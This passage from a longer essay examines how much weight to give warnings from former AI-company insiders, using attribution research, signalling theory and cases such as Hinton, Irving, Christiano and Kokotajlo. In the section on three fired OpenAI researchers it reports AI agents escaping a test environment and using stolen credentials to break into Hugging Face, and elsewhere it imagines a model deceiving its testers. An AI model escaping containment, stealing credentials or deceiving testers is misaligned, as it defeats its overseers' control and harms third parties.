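For a convert, it seems to matter most that listeners believe the old opinion was sincere, and next that the speaker gives them a reason for dropping it. Fritz describes several experiments in which politicians were penalized less for changing positions when they explained why. In one, by Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), a fictional president threatened another country and then backed down, and lost much less support after explaining why this was in the nation's interest. Fritz points out that this experiment made it clear that backing down had been the right decision, whereas nobody can assure an audience that a real warning is right. In the studies by Kreps and colleagues, explanations did not stop people from thinking leaders hypocritical. But when a leader's change followed a transforming experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death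 row, people thought the leader more courageous, though just as hypocritical.

Audiences may respond better to a former insider whose change of mind came from something that happened at work. "I read the arguments again and now find them convincing" is a good reason, but it is hard for a listener to picture. "I watched the model deceive the people who were testing it" describes an experience, and may also earn the speaker credit for courage. Whether the speaker deserves credit for being right depends on what the model did, not on courage.

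How harshly audiences judge a change of position also depends on its timing and the difficulty of the subject. Doherty, Dowling and Miller (2016) asked people about an invented state representative called Jones who had changed position. As Fritz reports, respondents judged Jones more harshly when the change was recent, presumably because a recent change looks more like opportunism. They were also harsher on subjects they felt able to judge for themselves, especially abortion. The first finding suggests that people leaving AI companies are likely to meet more suspicion, because most of them speak within days or weeks of resigning. The second suggests that they may be judged less harshly, because few listeners feel able to judge the safety of an AI model.

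Fritz doubts that these experiments show how people would treat a real leader. Participants read a few lines about a stranger and learned nothing about what that person stood to gain, how often they had changed position before, or how they looked and sounded when explaining the change. He suggests that people might believe in a change of mind if they knew the speaker stood to lose something by it. This is a reasonable guess, but he reports no test of it. His advice that leaders let people watch them explain the change is less convincing as a way to judge sincerity, because he also cites research in which people told lies from truths only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

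If the experiments left out information that would have made participants more generous, they also left out information that would have made them less generous. While seeking the Democratic nomination in 2019, Joe Biden dropped his support for a ban on federal funding for most abortions within days of reaffirming it. He said politics had nothing to do with it, and few believed him. Everything Fritz wants the audience to know, such as the timing and the possible gain, counted against Biden.

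This evidence suggests that a researcher who changes a forecast will lose less trust than a leader who changes a moral position. A person can revise a forecast, as Hinton did, without seeming to betray anything. Suppose Marta's chief executive had told the public for ten years that building powerful AI was a moral duty, because every delay would mean deaths that the technology could prevent. If the chief executive then resigned and called for a halt, many people would say that the talk of duty had never been sincere. The chief executive would probably know far more about the company than Marta does, but might be much less likely to be believed.

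## When the speaker's earlier position was misread

An audience that dismisses the chief executive's old talk of duty may be rejecting a sincere opinion. Audiences also make the opposite mistake, giving a speaker credit for abandoning an opinion the speaker never held. They usually infer that opinion from a job title or a headline. For example, a reader learns that a researcher has left Google, assumes that people who work at Google think AI is safe, and concludes that something alarming inside the company must have changed the researcher's mind.

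This is a poor assumption to make about AI companies. Many people were shocked in September 2026 when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that AI could kill all humans, but CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) pointed out that many top executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had already said similar things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed some of the earlier estimates: 10 to 20 per cent from Hinton, up to 20 per cent from Elon Musk, and 25 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Headlines and summaries also introduce errors. Hubinger gave "more than 10 per cent within a decade" as a personal estimate, but Financial Express reported it as a warning from Anthropic.

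### Reading a belief from a role

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, tested how readily people assume that others believe what they say in a role. In the first of three experiments, 51 students at Duke University read a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly by a student at another university. Some learnt that the writer could choose either side, and others that the exam question had assigned one. They then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). The Duke students' own attitudes averaged 32 on this scale.

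When writers had chosen their side freely, readers rated how pro-Castro they were at 59.6 for the pro-Castro essay and 17.4 for the anti-Castro essay. When the question had told writers which side to argue, the ratings were 44.1 and 22.9. Readers made some allowance for the instruction, but their ratings still differed by 21 points depending on which essay they had read.

Jones and Harris wondered whether some students had missed the instruction or doubted the story. In their second experiment, 97 students read an opening statement for a college debate, where people know that speakers often defend views they don't hold. Some of the students first had to write a speech for an assigned side. Students' estimates of the two assigned speakers' views still differed by about 18 points, and having just written a speech made no consistent difference. The students understood the situation, rating the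 freedom of the speaker told to defend Castro at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Carleton College's *Possible Explanations* reports that researchers have kept finding the effect with other topics for more than thirty years.

An AI company employee may present a product on stage, sign a blog post that the press office has edited, or say nothing in public for years. If people infer the employee's beliefs from this behaviour, as Duke students inferred beliefs from exam answers, a later warning will look like a reversal.

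In the third experiment, Jones and Harris tested the effect of a label by playing 121 men a taped speech for or against racial segregation. The speaker was a student from either Georgia or New Jersey, with a matching accent. The table gives listeners' ratings of his real views, from 15 (strongly for segregation) to 105 (strongly against).

| What the speaker did | Northern speaker | Southern speaker |
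|---|---|---|
| Chose to argue for segregation | 37.7 | 28.9 |
| Argued for segregation on instruction | 59.7 | 47.9 |
| Chose to argue against segregation | 90.1 | 80.8 |
| Argued against segregation on instruction | 89.5 | 73.2 |

Listeners thought the southerner more favourable to segregation in every row, by 9 to 16 points, even when he had freely chosen to speak against it. The stereotype was about right on average, since among the hundred listeners whose home states the researchers could trace, southerners were about 10 points more favourable to segregation than northerners. But the southerners differed a lot from each other, and Jones and Harris concluded that a southern home town was not a very informative guide to a student's opinion. Similarly, employees of AI companies may well be more hopeful about the technology than the public is, and still include people who expect it to kill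 everyone.

It is sometimes reasonable to infer a person's view from their role. In *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, Jennings (2010) worked out when readers should infer nothing about an author's opinion from an assigned essay. The instructor must have ignored the students' opinions when assigning sides, and the assignment must have constrained students of every opinion equally. In practice, an instructor might give the pro-Castro side to a student who admires Castro, and a student who detests him might write a half-hearted defence.

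Jennings expressed the second possibility in a formula. If *a* is the author's own attitude, *p* the position requested and *s* the strength of the pressure, from 0 to 1, the essay's position will on average be

*a*(1 − *s*) + *ps*.

With pressure of one half, a writer at −2 who has to argue for +2 will write a neutral essay, and a writer already at +2 will write a strong one. A strong essay is therefore some evidence of a strong opinion, even when the position was assigned. Readers' estimates agreed well with this model, though Jennings had chosen the value of *s* that fitted them best. He also accepted that the estimates were probably wrong, because other researchers had asked the writers what they thought and found that readers' estimates were too close to the position argued in the essay.

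People and companies choose each other, so a job is some evidence of what its holder believes. The belief it suggests depends on the job, and a post on a safety team suggests worry about AI risks.

### What Hinton changed his mind about

Hinton had been at Google for more than two years when The New Yorker published Raffi Khatchadourian's article *The Doomsday Invention* in November 2015. It described a meeting at the Royal Society in London where Hinton was asked about the future of AI. He said there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". He expected political systems to use AI "to terrorize people", and said he continued the research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He did not expect machines to match human intelligence before 2070.

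By the spring of 2023, Hinton expected machines to become smarter than people sooner than he once had. In March he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be less than 20 years off. He later told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and obviously no longer thought so. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in an interview that Fortune (2023) reported on 4 May.

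He also explained why. Neural networks had seemed to learn much more slowly than people, because training them takes enormous amounts of data and energy. But GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year, could pick up new things quickly once trained. He told the BBC, in remarks that Fortune (2023) carried on 2 May, that unlike brains, many copies of the same digital model can learn separately and share what they learn instantly, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them learned.

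This was a real change of mind, and a listener should count it as evidence about timing. But his reasons were public, and GPT-4 belonged to a competitor of his employer, so someone who understands those reasons can judge them without giving his conversion much extra weight. He had always been pessimistic about whether people could control machines smarter than themselves, and now he thought the danger he had seen in 2015 was closer. A listener who assumes he once thought such machines would be easy to control, and learned otherwise at Google, will give his warning about control too much weight by crediting him with a change of mind he didn't have.

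Since Hinton's main change concerned timing, his earlier forecasts matter too. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. Readers of the online forum thread *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* were arguing about this in 2023, and one thought he had been mostly right about the technology but completely wrong about the need for radiologists. He had expected too much too soon on medical images, and he came to think he had expected too little on general intelligence. These errors don't show whether his next forecast will be too early or too late, but together they are a reason to put a wide margin around his dates.

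He also changed his mind about jobs. In 2018 he had said that AI was "not going to replace you", but by 2023 he feared for people's jobs. His attitude to his own part in developing AI changed too. When people asked how he could work on something so dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, about pursuing whatever is "technically sweet". He told The New York Times that he no longer said that, and that a part of him regretted his life's work. He had changed his mind about what he should do about the danger, and that probably deserves some of the admiration it received.

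The forum thread shows how easily a change in a speaker's audience can be confused with a change in his views. One reader remarked that it was "already apparent that Hinton considered AI potentially dangerous". Another wrote that he had "suddenly become the most high profile and credible public voice on AI risk". Both were right, and his audience had changed more than his views.

The other misreading was that Hinton, a loyal employee, had turned on Google. It was a natural one, because the New York Times reported that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had resigned, and that he had now joined critics who thought those companies were "racing toward danger". CNN and Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* both reported the correction he made in his resignation post.

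Hinton's complaint in the interview was milder. He thought Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the year before, but Microsoft had now added a chatbot to its search engine, and Google was hurrying to release similar technology in a race that might be impossible to stop. He was criticizing competition more than one company's conduct. In a talk that month, reported by MIT Sloan, his big worry was how to make sure that machines smarter than people would do things that benefit people. Years later he gave the same account in a TMTPost interview, published as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, saying he had wanted to warn people that AI smarter than they are might not need them and might take over.

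Hinton's resignation is therefore almost no evidence that Google was careless with safety. He was free to say that it was, and he praised the company instead. Courtesy towards former colleagues may explain some of the praise, but anyone who cites him against Google is attributing to him a criticism he disowned.

### People who took the job because they were worried

Bilal Chughtai worked on safety and alignment, the attempt to make AI systems want what people want, at Google DeepMind. Josh Engels worked on the company's AGI safety team. Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that Engels's decision to leave surprised some of his friends and family, since he had enjoyed the work and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. People who join such teams usually already think that AI could be dangerous. Chughtai wrote that the systems he met when he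 entered the field in early 2022 were far less capable than today's, so he may well have grown more worried, but that is a change of degree from his earlier view.

For safety staff, the more revealing change is often in their opinion of their employer. Suppose that Marta, the invented safety tester, always expected AI to be dangerous and joined her company because she thought it would handle the danger better than its rivals. If she leaves because she no longer thinks so, she has changed her mind about the company, which she could observe from the inside, but not about AI. An audience that hears "AI expert now fears AI" will wrongly think her fear is new.

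David Robinson's departure from OpenAI fits this description fairly well. He helped draft the company's preparedness framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities in new models, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026) gives his reason for leaving as a broken "culture". According to Financial Express, he argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear was no longer enough. Robinson had helped run this process for more than three years, and "no longer" implies that he may once have found it adequate. If so, he has changed his mind about something he knew at first hand.

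The "further expert warning" in Milmo's headline came from Geoffrey Irving, who wrote in Time that there was "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI smarter than people. Because the headline covered both stories, a hurried reader could mistake Irving for another employee who had just quit. He had left OpenAI in 2019 and later left DeepMind, and by the autumn of 2026 he was chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit research organisation he had co-founded.

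Irving's worry was not new either. In 2018, while at OpenAI, he published *AI safety via debate* with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. They proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, because some tasks would be too complicated for people to assess directly. Reed (2026) interviewed him on 29 June 2026, three months before the essay in Time. They discussed what might go wrong with the companies' plans, and whether governments should slow development until somebody knows which safety methods to trust. Irving expected a "phase shift" as models moved beyond human intelligence.

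Irving has therefore worked on the problem for at least eight years, and it would be wrong to call him a convert to the view that AI is dangerous. But it is unclear whether he would have said 50 per cent in 2018, because a research paper on supervising AI does not commit its writers to any probability of extinction. He may have become much more pessimistic since then. Anyone who treats the number as news about AI needs to know what number he would have given before.

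In an April 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, Christiano gave a probability of 20 per cent that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. In September 2026 he said that he saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term" and that most people could die. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually "and be made safe". That description makes his warning look like a reversal, but given his 2023 estimate, the main change seems to be the timing, as it was for Hinton. He announced the change while joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team, so he was not leaving an employer in protest.

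### A sceptic and an activist

People were publicly arguing about whether converts had really changed their minds before the AI companies existed. In July 2012 Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, announced in The New York Times that he was a "converted skeptic" on climate change. Three years earlier, he wrote, he had found problems in climate studies that made him doubt whether the world was warming. He then led a team, Berkeley Earth, that reanalysed the temperature records. Part of the funding came from a foundation of the industrialist Charles Koch, whose money had also gone to opponents of climate policy. Muller now thought that the warming was real and that people had caused almost all of it.

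Critics replied that he had never been a sceptic in the ordinary sense. In a 2003 magazine column, he had written that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was likely to prove the greatest pollutant in human history. He became known as a sceptic largely because he attacked the "hockey stick", a famous graph of past temperatures. In 2011 he had told the Huffington Post that he had never been a sceptic, except in the way scientists should be.

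The two accounts may be compatible, because Muller could doubt the quality of the temperature records while thinking that carbon dioxide was dangerous. If he did, his change of mind is good evidence that those particular doubts had an answer, since he had raised them and then tested them. It is weak evidence that the data would persuade someone who thought the whole subject was a fraud, the kind of person the word "converted" invited readers to picture.

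Mark Lynas, the environmentalist whose speech Lyons and colleagues used in their experiment, faced a different objection, which concerned how important he had been to the campaign against GM crops. Nobody seriously disputes that he opposed them. He apologised in 2013 for having spent several years tearing them up, and his book *Seeds of Science* (2018) describes night-time raids on fields. But he also said that he had helped to start the movement in the mid-1990s. Some who had campaigned at the time answered that he had been one participant among many, and that he and his new admirers were inflating his importance. Lynas has stood by his account, pointing to what he wrote and did in the campaign's early years.

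If Lynas sincerely opposed GM crops and the research persuaded him, the size of his role in the movement matters less to a listener trying to learn about the crops, because it does not affect how good the research was. It does affect how much he gave up, since a leader has more standing among fellow campaigners to lose than an ordinary participant. It also affects how others may use his change of mind. "A founder of the movement now rejects it" suggests that the case against GM crops has failed among the people who first made it, but that inference depends on whether he was a founder, which is disputed.

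### The arithmetic of an uncertain past

In the earlier calculation, a loyal employee's warning was ten times as likely if a company's safety practice was inadequate as if it was adequate. A standing critic's warning was only 1.5 times as likely. The listener knew which of the two was speaking, but real listeners often don't.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the speaker used to be loyal and a 10 per cent chance that the speaker was always a critic. If practice is inadequate, the probability of a warning is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.108. If practice is adequate, it is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.062. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or about 1.75. A 10 per cent chance of being wrong about the speaker's past therefore removes nearly all the force of the warning.

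| Chance that the speaker was always a critic | Likelihood ratio of the warning | Listener's probability of inadequate practice (0.30 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 3.6 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 0.39 |

The fall is so steep because critics warn so much more often than loyal employees. Suppose 900 of 1,000 such speakers are loyal and 100 are critics, and 30 per cent of their companies have inadequate practice. About 69 of the critics will issue a warning, but only about 7 of the loyal employees will. Roughly nine in ten warnings therefore come from people who were critics all along. A listener who first thought the speaker very probably loyal should, after hearing the warning, think the speaker was very probably a critic.

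These figures rest on the assumption that anyone who was not loyal was a full-time campaigner, but worried employees rarely are. Safety staff have colleagues, contracts and often some faith in their company's plans, so they warn the public less readily than campaigners do. Suppose such an employee would speak out with probability 0.2 if practice is inadequate and 0.05 if it is adequate. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which would raise the listener's probability that practice is inadequate from 0.30 to 0.63. Someone who was always afraid of AI but used to trust the company can therefore still be a good witness about the company. The most serious error is to mistake someone who would have condemned any AI company for someone who needed strong reasons to do so.

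### Checking what a speaker used to think

The best evidence of a speaker's past opinion is something they said or wrote before they had any reason to describe that opinion. Hinton's 2015 remarks and Christiano's 2023 estimates both qualify, and both can be found in minutes. Old research papers, podcasts, talks to specialists and posts on technical forums are usually more revealing than anything the person said for an employer, because people easily mistake an assigned position for a personal one, as Jones and Harris showed. A description of the speaker's job also helps.

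A listener should check what the speaker used to think about the particular claim in the warning. "Was she worried about AI?" is too broad, since the answer may be yes about misuse by governments, no about extinction and unknown about her own company. An earlier forecast with a date or probability is especially useful because it shows how far the speaker has moved. If there isn't one, an interviewer can ask what the speaker's estimate was, but people who have changed their minds may misremember their earlier views, and those telling a story about changing their minds have some reason to exaggerate the change.

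Finding no record of earlier criticism strengthens the evidence only modestly. Suppose that four in five critics would have left some public trace of their views, and a search finds none. The chance that the speaker was always a critic falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, but the likelihood ratio rises only from 1.75 to 2.6, which takes the listener's probability to 0.53. A positive sign of the old opinion, such as an article defending the company or a colleague who remembers arguing with the speaker about it, is much stronger evidence than silence, which a confidentiality agreement can also produce. In September 2026 people argued over this kind of evidence in the case of Jacob Coxon.

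People who have worried for years could object that this penalizes them for having been early. A researcher may hold the same opinion for a decade because the evidence kept supporting it, and on Goldman's test of track records, a critic who was right throughout did better than a convert who was wrong until last month. The objection is fair about the speaker's judgement. Someone who had never heard of Irving learns from his essay that a person who has spent years on the problem puts the chance of disaster at one in two. But they should not infer that Irving recently saw something that shocked him.

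Long study is also hard to separate from long conviction, because many people go into AI safety already persuaded by arguments about the danger. Their later research may or may not have tested that belief. It helps to ask whether they have ever revised a view in a direction they did not expect, and whether they would say what could make them less afraid. It also helps to compare their old predictions with what happened. People who have worried for a long time have an advantage here, because someone who changed sides last month has made few checkable predictions from the new side.

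## What the speaker gives up and what the speaker gains

A listener who has confirmed from the record that a former insider really did change their mind, or lose faith in an employer, may still wonder why the insider is saying so in public. Admirers usually point to the salary or shares the speaker gave up, and detractors to the new job, book or television appearances that followed, but both the losses and the gains matter.

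### When a cost shows sincerity

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when people can learn something they can't observe directly from someone's costly act. His example was education. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able worker 1, but employers can't tell them apart at an interview. A year of study costs the less able worker 1 in effort and money, and the able worker half as much. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has studied for a year and a half, and 1 to everyone else.

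The less able worker would spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, and so doesn't study. The able worker spends only 0.75 for the same gain, and so does. Any requirement between one and two years separates the two groups. If employers required less than a year, everyone would study, and if they required more than two, nobody would. Employers can identify able workers by their diplomas even if those workers learned nothing at college, because the others would not find a diploma worth getting.

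Resigning from a well-paid job differs from this because losing shares costs an insincere person as much as a sincere one, so the two can differ only in what they get in return. Suppose Marta, the invented safety tester, would lose shares worth $500,000 by warning the public. The attention would bring her speaking fees and job offers worth $300,000. She also cares about the danger, and would pay $400,000 to have people hear about it. She comes out $200,000 ahead by speaking, so she speaks. Her colleague Paul thinks the company is safe but would enjoy the attention. He would lose $500,000 to gain $300,000, so he stays quiet. A listener who hears a warning can therefore infer that it comes from someone like Marta.

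The sacrifice is evidence of sincerity here only because it is larger than Paul's gain. If the shares were worth $200,000, both would speak. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the cost minus the gain, not on the cost alone. But a gain doesn't prove insincerity. Without the fees and job offers, Marta would be $100,000 worse off by speaking, and she would keep quiet about a danger she believes in.

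*The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), by the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, names three conditions that can help a listener decide whether to believe a speaker who may have reasons to mislead and whose character is unknown: a penalty for lying, a chance that somebody will check, and something the speaker visibly gives up in order to speak. Unlike a penalty for lying, which Hume also wanted his witnesses to face, this sacrifice falls on honest speakers and liars alike, so it shows only that the speaker cares about the result at least that much. For example, a tobacco company that spends $10 million fighting a smoking ban shows that it cares about the ban, but the spending isn't evidence that smoking is safe.

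A speaker may also be sincere but wrong. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transport worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that the Day of Judgment would begin on 21 May. The spending was strong evidence that he meant what he said. But a sacrifice can at most rule out lying, and most mistaken forecasts aren't lies.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

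Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on forecasting and evaluating dangerous abilities in AI systems. He left in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for life. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to a Vox report quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Staff who refused to sign, as Kokotajlo did, stood to lose shares they had already earned.

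Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the shares at about $2 million. In an online discussion that the forum user simeon_c opened in 2024, Kokotajlo said the shares were hard to value but were probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He clarified that the family kept $15 for every $85 given up. If both rough figures are right, he was prepared to let the family's net worth fall from about $2.35 million to about $350,000. He added that they were doing fine.

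OpenAI backed down after Vox published the terms in May 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer and one of the executives who had signed such agreements for the company, apologised to staff for the wording, which had been standard since 2019. He said his team had noticed it about a month earlier, according to Business Insider. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed. This memo, described in a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, also released people from promises not to criticise the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered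 most former employees, not all.

Kokotajlo kept his shares, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* (2026), an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. But in July 2026, The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* still introduced him as a man who "walked away from $2 million". The host of 80,000 Hours, a podcast on careers and global problems, more carefully said that he had risked the money.

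The outcome makes little difference to what Kokotajlo's refusal shows about his sincerity, which depends on what he expected to lose when he refused. In the forum discussion, he wrote of the equity as something he "gave up". Even if he had privately thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would enforce the terms, his expected loss was about $1 million, more than two-fifths of what his family had. But speaking out did not leave him $2 million poorer, and it would be a mistake to count the loss again each time he gives an interview.

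He told the forum that he took the risk to keep his ability to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and media attention scared him a little. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had signed on joining, so he could give his opinion of OpenAI but not reveal its secrets. His refusal is therefore good evidence that he distrusted the company and valued his freedom to say so. It has almost no bearing on his later forecast, which Sözcü reports as a 70 per cent chance that the present course ends in a catastrophe such as human extinction. That forecast has to be judged on his reasoning and his record as a forecaster.

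The same discussion shows how a community can make a sacrifice weaker evidence of sincerity by repaying it. simeon_c proposed that funders repay Kokotajlo part of what he had lost, as thanks and to encourage others. In the invented example, a donor who promised to repay $250,000 of the lost shares would cut Paul's loss to $250,000, less than the $300,000 he stands to gain, and Paul would start issuing warnings too. A promise of $150,000 would still leave him worse off. Modest repayment can thus encourage sincere people without attracting insincere ones, though no donor can tell how much would be too much.

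Another participant thought that anyone who had signed an agreement never to criticise a major AI company should probably be barred from leadership in AI safety. If many in the field agree, refusing to sign has a career benefit as well as a cost. Others wanted to spend the money on suing OpenAI over the terms, which would have helped everyone who left. Publicity later achieved most of this. Since May 2024, people leaving OpenAI have been able to criticise it at much less financial risk. This is better for the public, but it makes each criticism a weaker sign of conviction than Kokotajlo's was.

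### Three researchers who did not choose to go

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. At the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

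Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In posts collected in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that a manager told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. He had also been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think, and he believed these warnings were the real reason he was fired. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that the three were not the first people pushed out under suspicious circumstances.

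OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company was not more specific. OpenAI's account and the researchers' may describe the same conversations, since a researcher can think a detail harmless and necessary for an outside audit when the company's lawyers consider it confidential. The text of the policy and METR's record of what it received would do much to settle the matter. An employer may have legal reasons for not discussing a dismissal, but it may also stay silent because its case is weak.

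The three lost their jobs, as Kokotajlo did, but their loss isn't the same evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI made the decision and could have fired an insincere employee just as easily. If they had known that talking to METR might get them fired and had kept doing it, that would count as a sacrifice, but Korbak's surprise suggests that he didn't know.

Dismissal also gives a person a grievance, which could explain what they say next. How much this matters depends on the statement. Korbak reported at first hand what a manager told him, and even someone with a grudge has reason not to invent a conversation that the manager can contradict. His belief about the company's real motive is an inference, and an injured person is more likely than most to infer the worst. The grievance can't explain his concern about monitoring, because he and Balesni were the first two names on a widely discussed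 paper on that subject in July 2025, more than a year before OpenAI dismissed them. An earlier record can make a supposed conversion less impressive in other cases, but here it protects the speakers against a charge of spite.

OpenAI had fired people on similar grounds before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a safety document that he had sent to outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said he had earlier annoyed the company by complaining to its board about weak security. OpenAI denied firing him over those complaints. The two similar disputes could mean that the company punishes candour, or that people who worry about safety tend to consult outsiders more than its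 rules allow.

### Gains a speaker may be after

A person can also change position because the new one brings greater rewards. These can include an audience, donations, investment, a competing business and political allies, and there are documented examples of each among people who have warned about technology. In each case, the reward does not prove that the person gave the warning to get it.

Kokotajlo gained an audience after founding the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose scenario *AI 2027* drew about a million visitors in its first few weeks. The non-profit needs donors who take its forecasts of disaster seriously, so he now has a professional interest in alarming people. He said on 80,000 Hours that he wanted to wake up the world to what the companies say they are building. The audience probably didn't motivate his original refusal, since he had accepted the loss of most of his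 wealth before any of this existed, but it is more likely to have influenced what he has said since.

Tristan Harris, once a design ethicist at Google, became famous for criticising technology that captures people's attention, and appeared in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. By April 2026 he was warning of existential risks from AI in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). Harris has said that he tried to change Google from within and got nowhere. His attempt is documented: in 2013, while still employed there, he circulated a slide deck urging colleagues to distract people less. His sincerity about attention is well supported, but he learned at Google how companies design apps, which gives him less special knowledge of whether machines will escape human control.

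After leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay arguing that AGI was likely by 2027 and that the United States was unprepared for it. He then started an investment fund of the same name, which was managing more than $1.5 billion a year later. He has presented the fund as a bet that his team understands what is coming better than other investors do. Much of his gain depends on the forecast being true, and someone who only wanted attention would not need to put money on it. But a fund manager also earns fees in the meantime, and the prices of AI shares can rise because investors believe a forecast, whether or not it is right. Listeners can therefore learn something by asking whether a speaker profits if the claim is true or if people believe it.

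A former employee can also speak against one interest in order to serve another. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) interviewed a researcher named Ho, who had just left OpenAI to start a company and thought the leading AI companies were overvalued. Much of his wealth was in OpenAI shares that he could not sell, and he said he was stressed about what would happen to them. His claim went against his interest in those shares, which makes him sound disinterested. But he also argued that there was money to be made in applications the laboratories had neglected, and investors were showing heavy interest in his day-old company. Ho was not warning about safety, and he may be right about the prices, but his case shows that it is misleading to consider his shares without also considering his company.

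Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI, left its board in 2018, and sued it in early 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its non-profit mission. By then he owned a competitor, xAI, as OpenAI soon pointed out. He has said that he left because Tesla was competing for the same engineers and because he disagreed with some of what the OpenAI team wanted to do. OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* that he had agreed in 2017 to a for-profit structure, and quit after it refused him full control and rejected a merger with Tesla. Musk gave his explanation in 2019, years before the lawsuit, and OpenAI gave its account during it. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, Musk signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which would have suited a company that was starting late. But he had been comparing AI to summoning a demon since 2014, so rivalry may explain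 whom he attacks and when, but not why he thinks the technology is dangerous.

Political allies are harder to count as a reward, since a person who wants a law passed will naturally seek out politicians. While running for the Democratic nomination to the US Senate, Ross Lajeunesse, formerly Google's head of international relations, published an essay on why he had left the company. He said he left because of its plans for a censored search engine in China and its sexist, homophobic and racist working practices. Having stood up to a giant company helps a candidate, but Lajeunesse had worked in politics before he joined Google, so he may not have written the essay to help his campaign. Critics of Jacob Coxon alleged in September 2026 that he had coordinated his resignation with political campaigners.

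### The prodigal techbro

Lajeunesse is one of the main examples in Maria Farrell's essay *The Prodigal Techbro* (The Conversationalist, March 2020). Farrell, who had long worked with digital-rights groups, took her title from the biblical parable of a son who wastes his inheritance and comes home to a feast, to the annoyance of the brother who stayed and worked. Her prodigals are technology executives who suddenly see their former employers as toxic and reinvent themselves as experts on taming them. She repeatedly wishes them well, but objects that newspapers, funders and publishers reward them with attention that activists who saw the problem years earlier never receive.

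One of her three arguments is about incentives. She asks why anyone would do the right thing from the beginning if late converts get the salary first and the moral authority afterwards. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when they don't bear the consequences of carelessness. Someone with doubts might stay a few years longer if leaving late doesn't hurt their reputation. That seems more plausible than many people joining Google in 2008 with a plan to repent in 2019.

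Lajeunesse wrote that Google had changed. Farrell answers that outsiders were already criticising its tax avoidance, labour practices and treatment of privacy while he worked there. She writes that "Google didn't change" but had started treating some insiders as it already treated outsiders. If she is right, his conversion adds hardly anything to what the public knew about those practices, though he may still be a useful witness about matters that outsiders couldn't see, such as the Chinese search engine.

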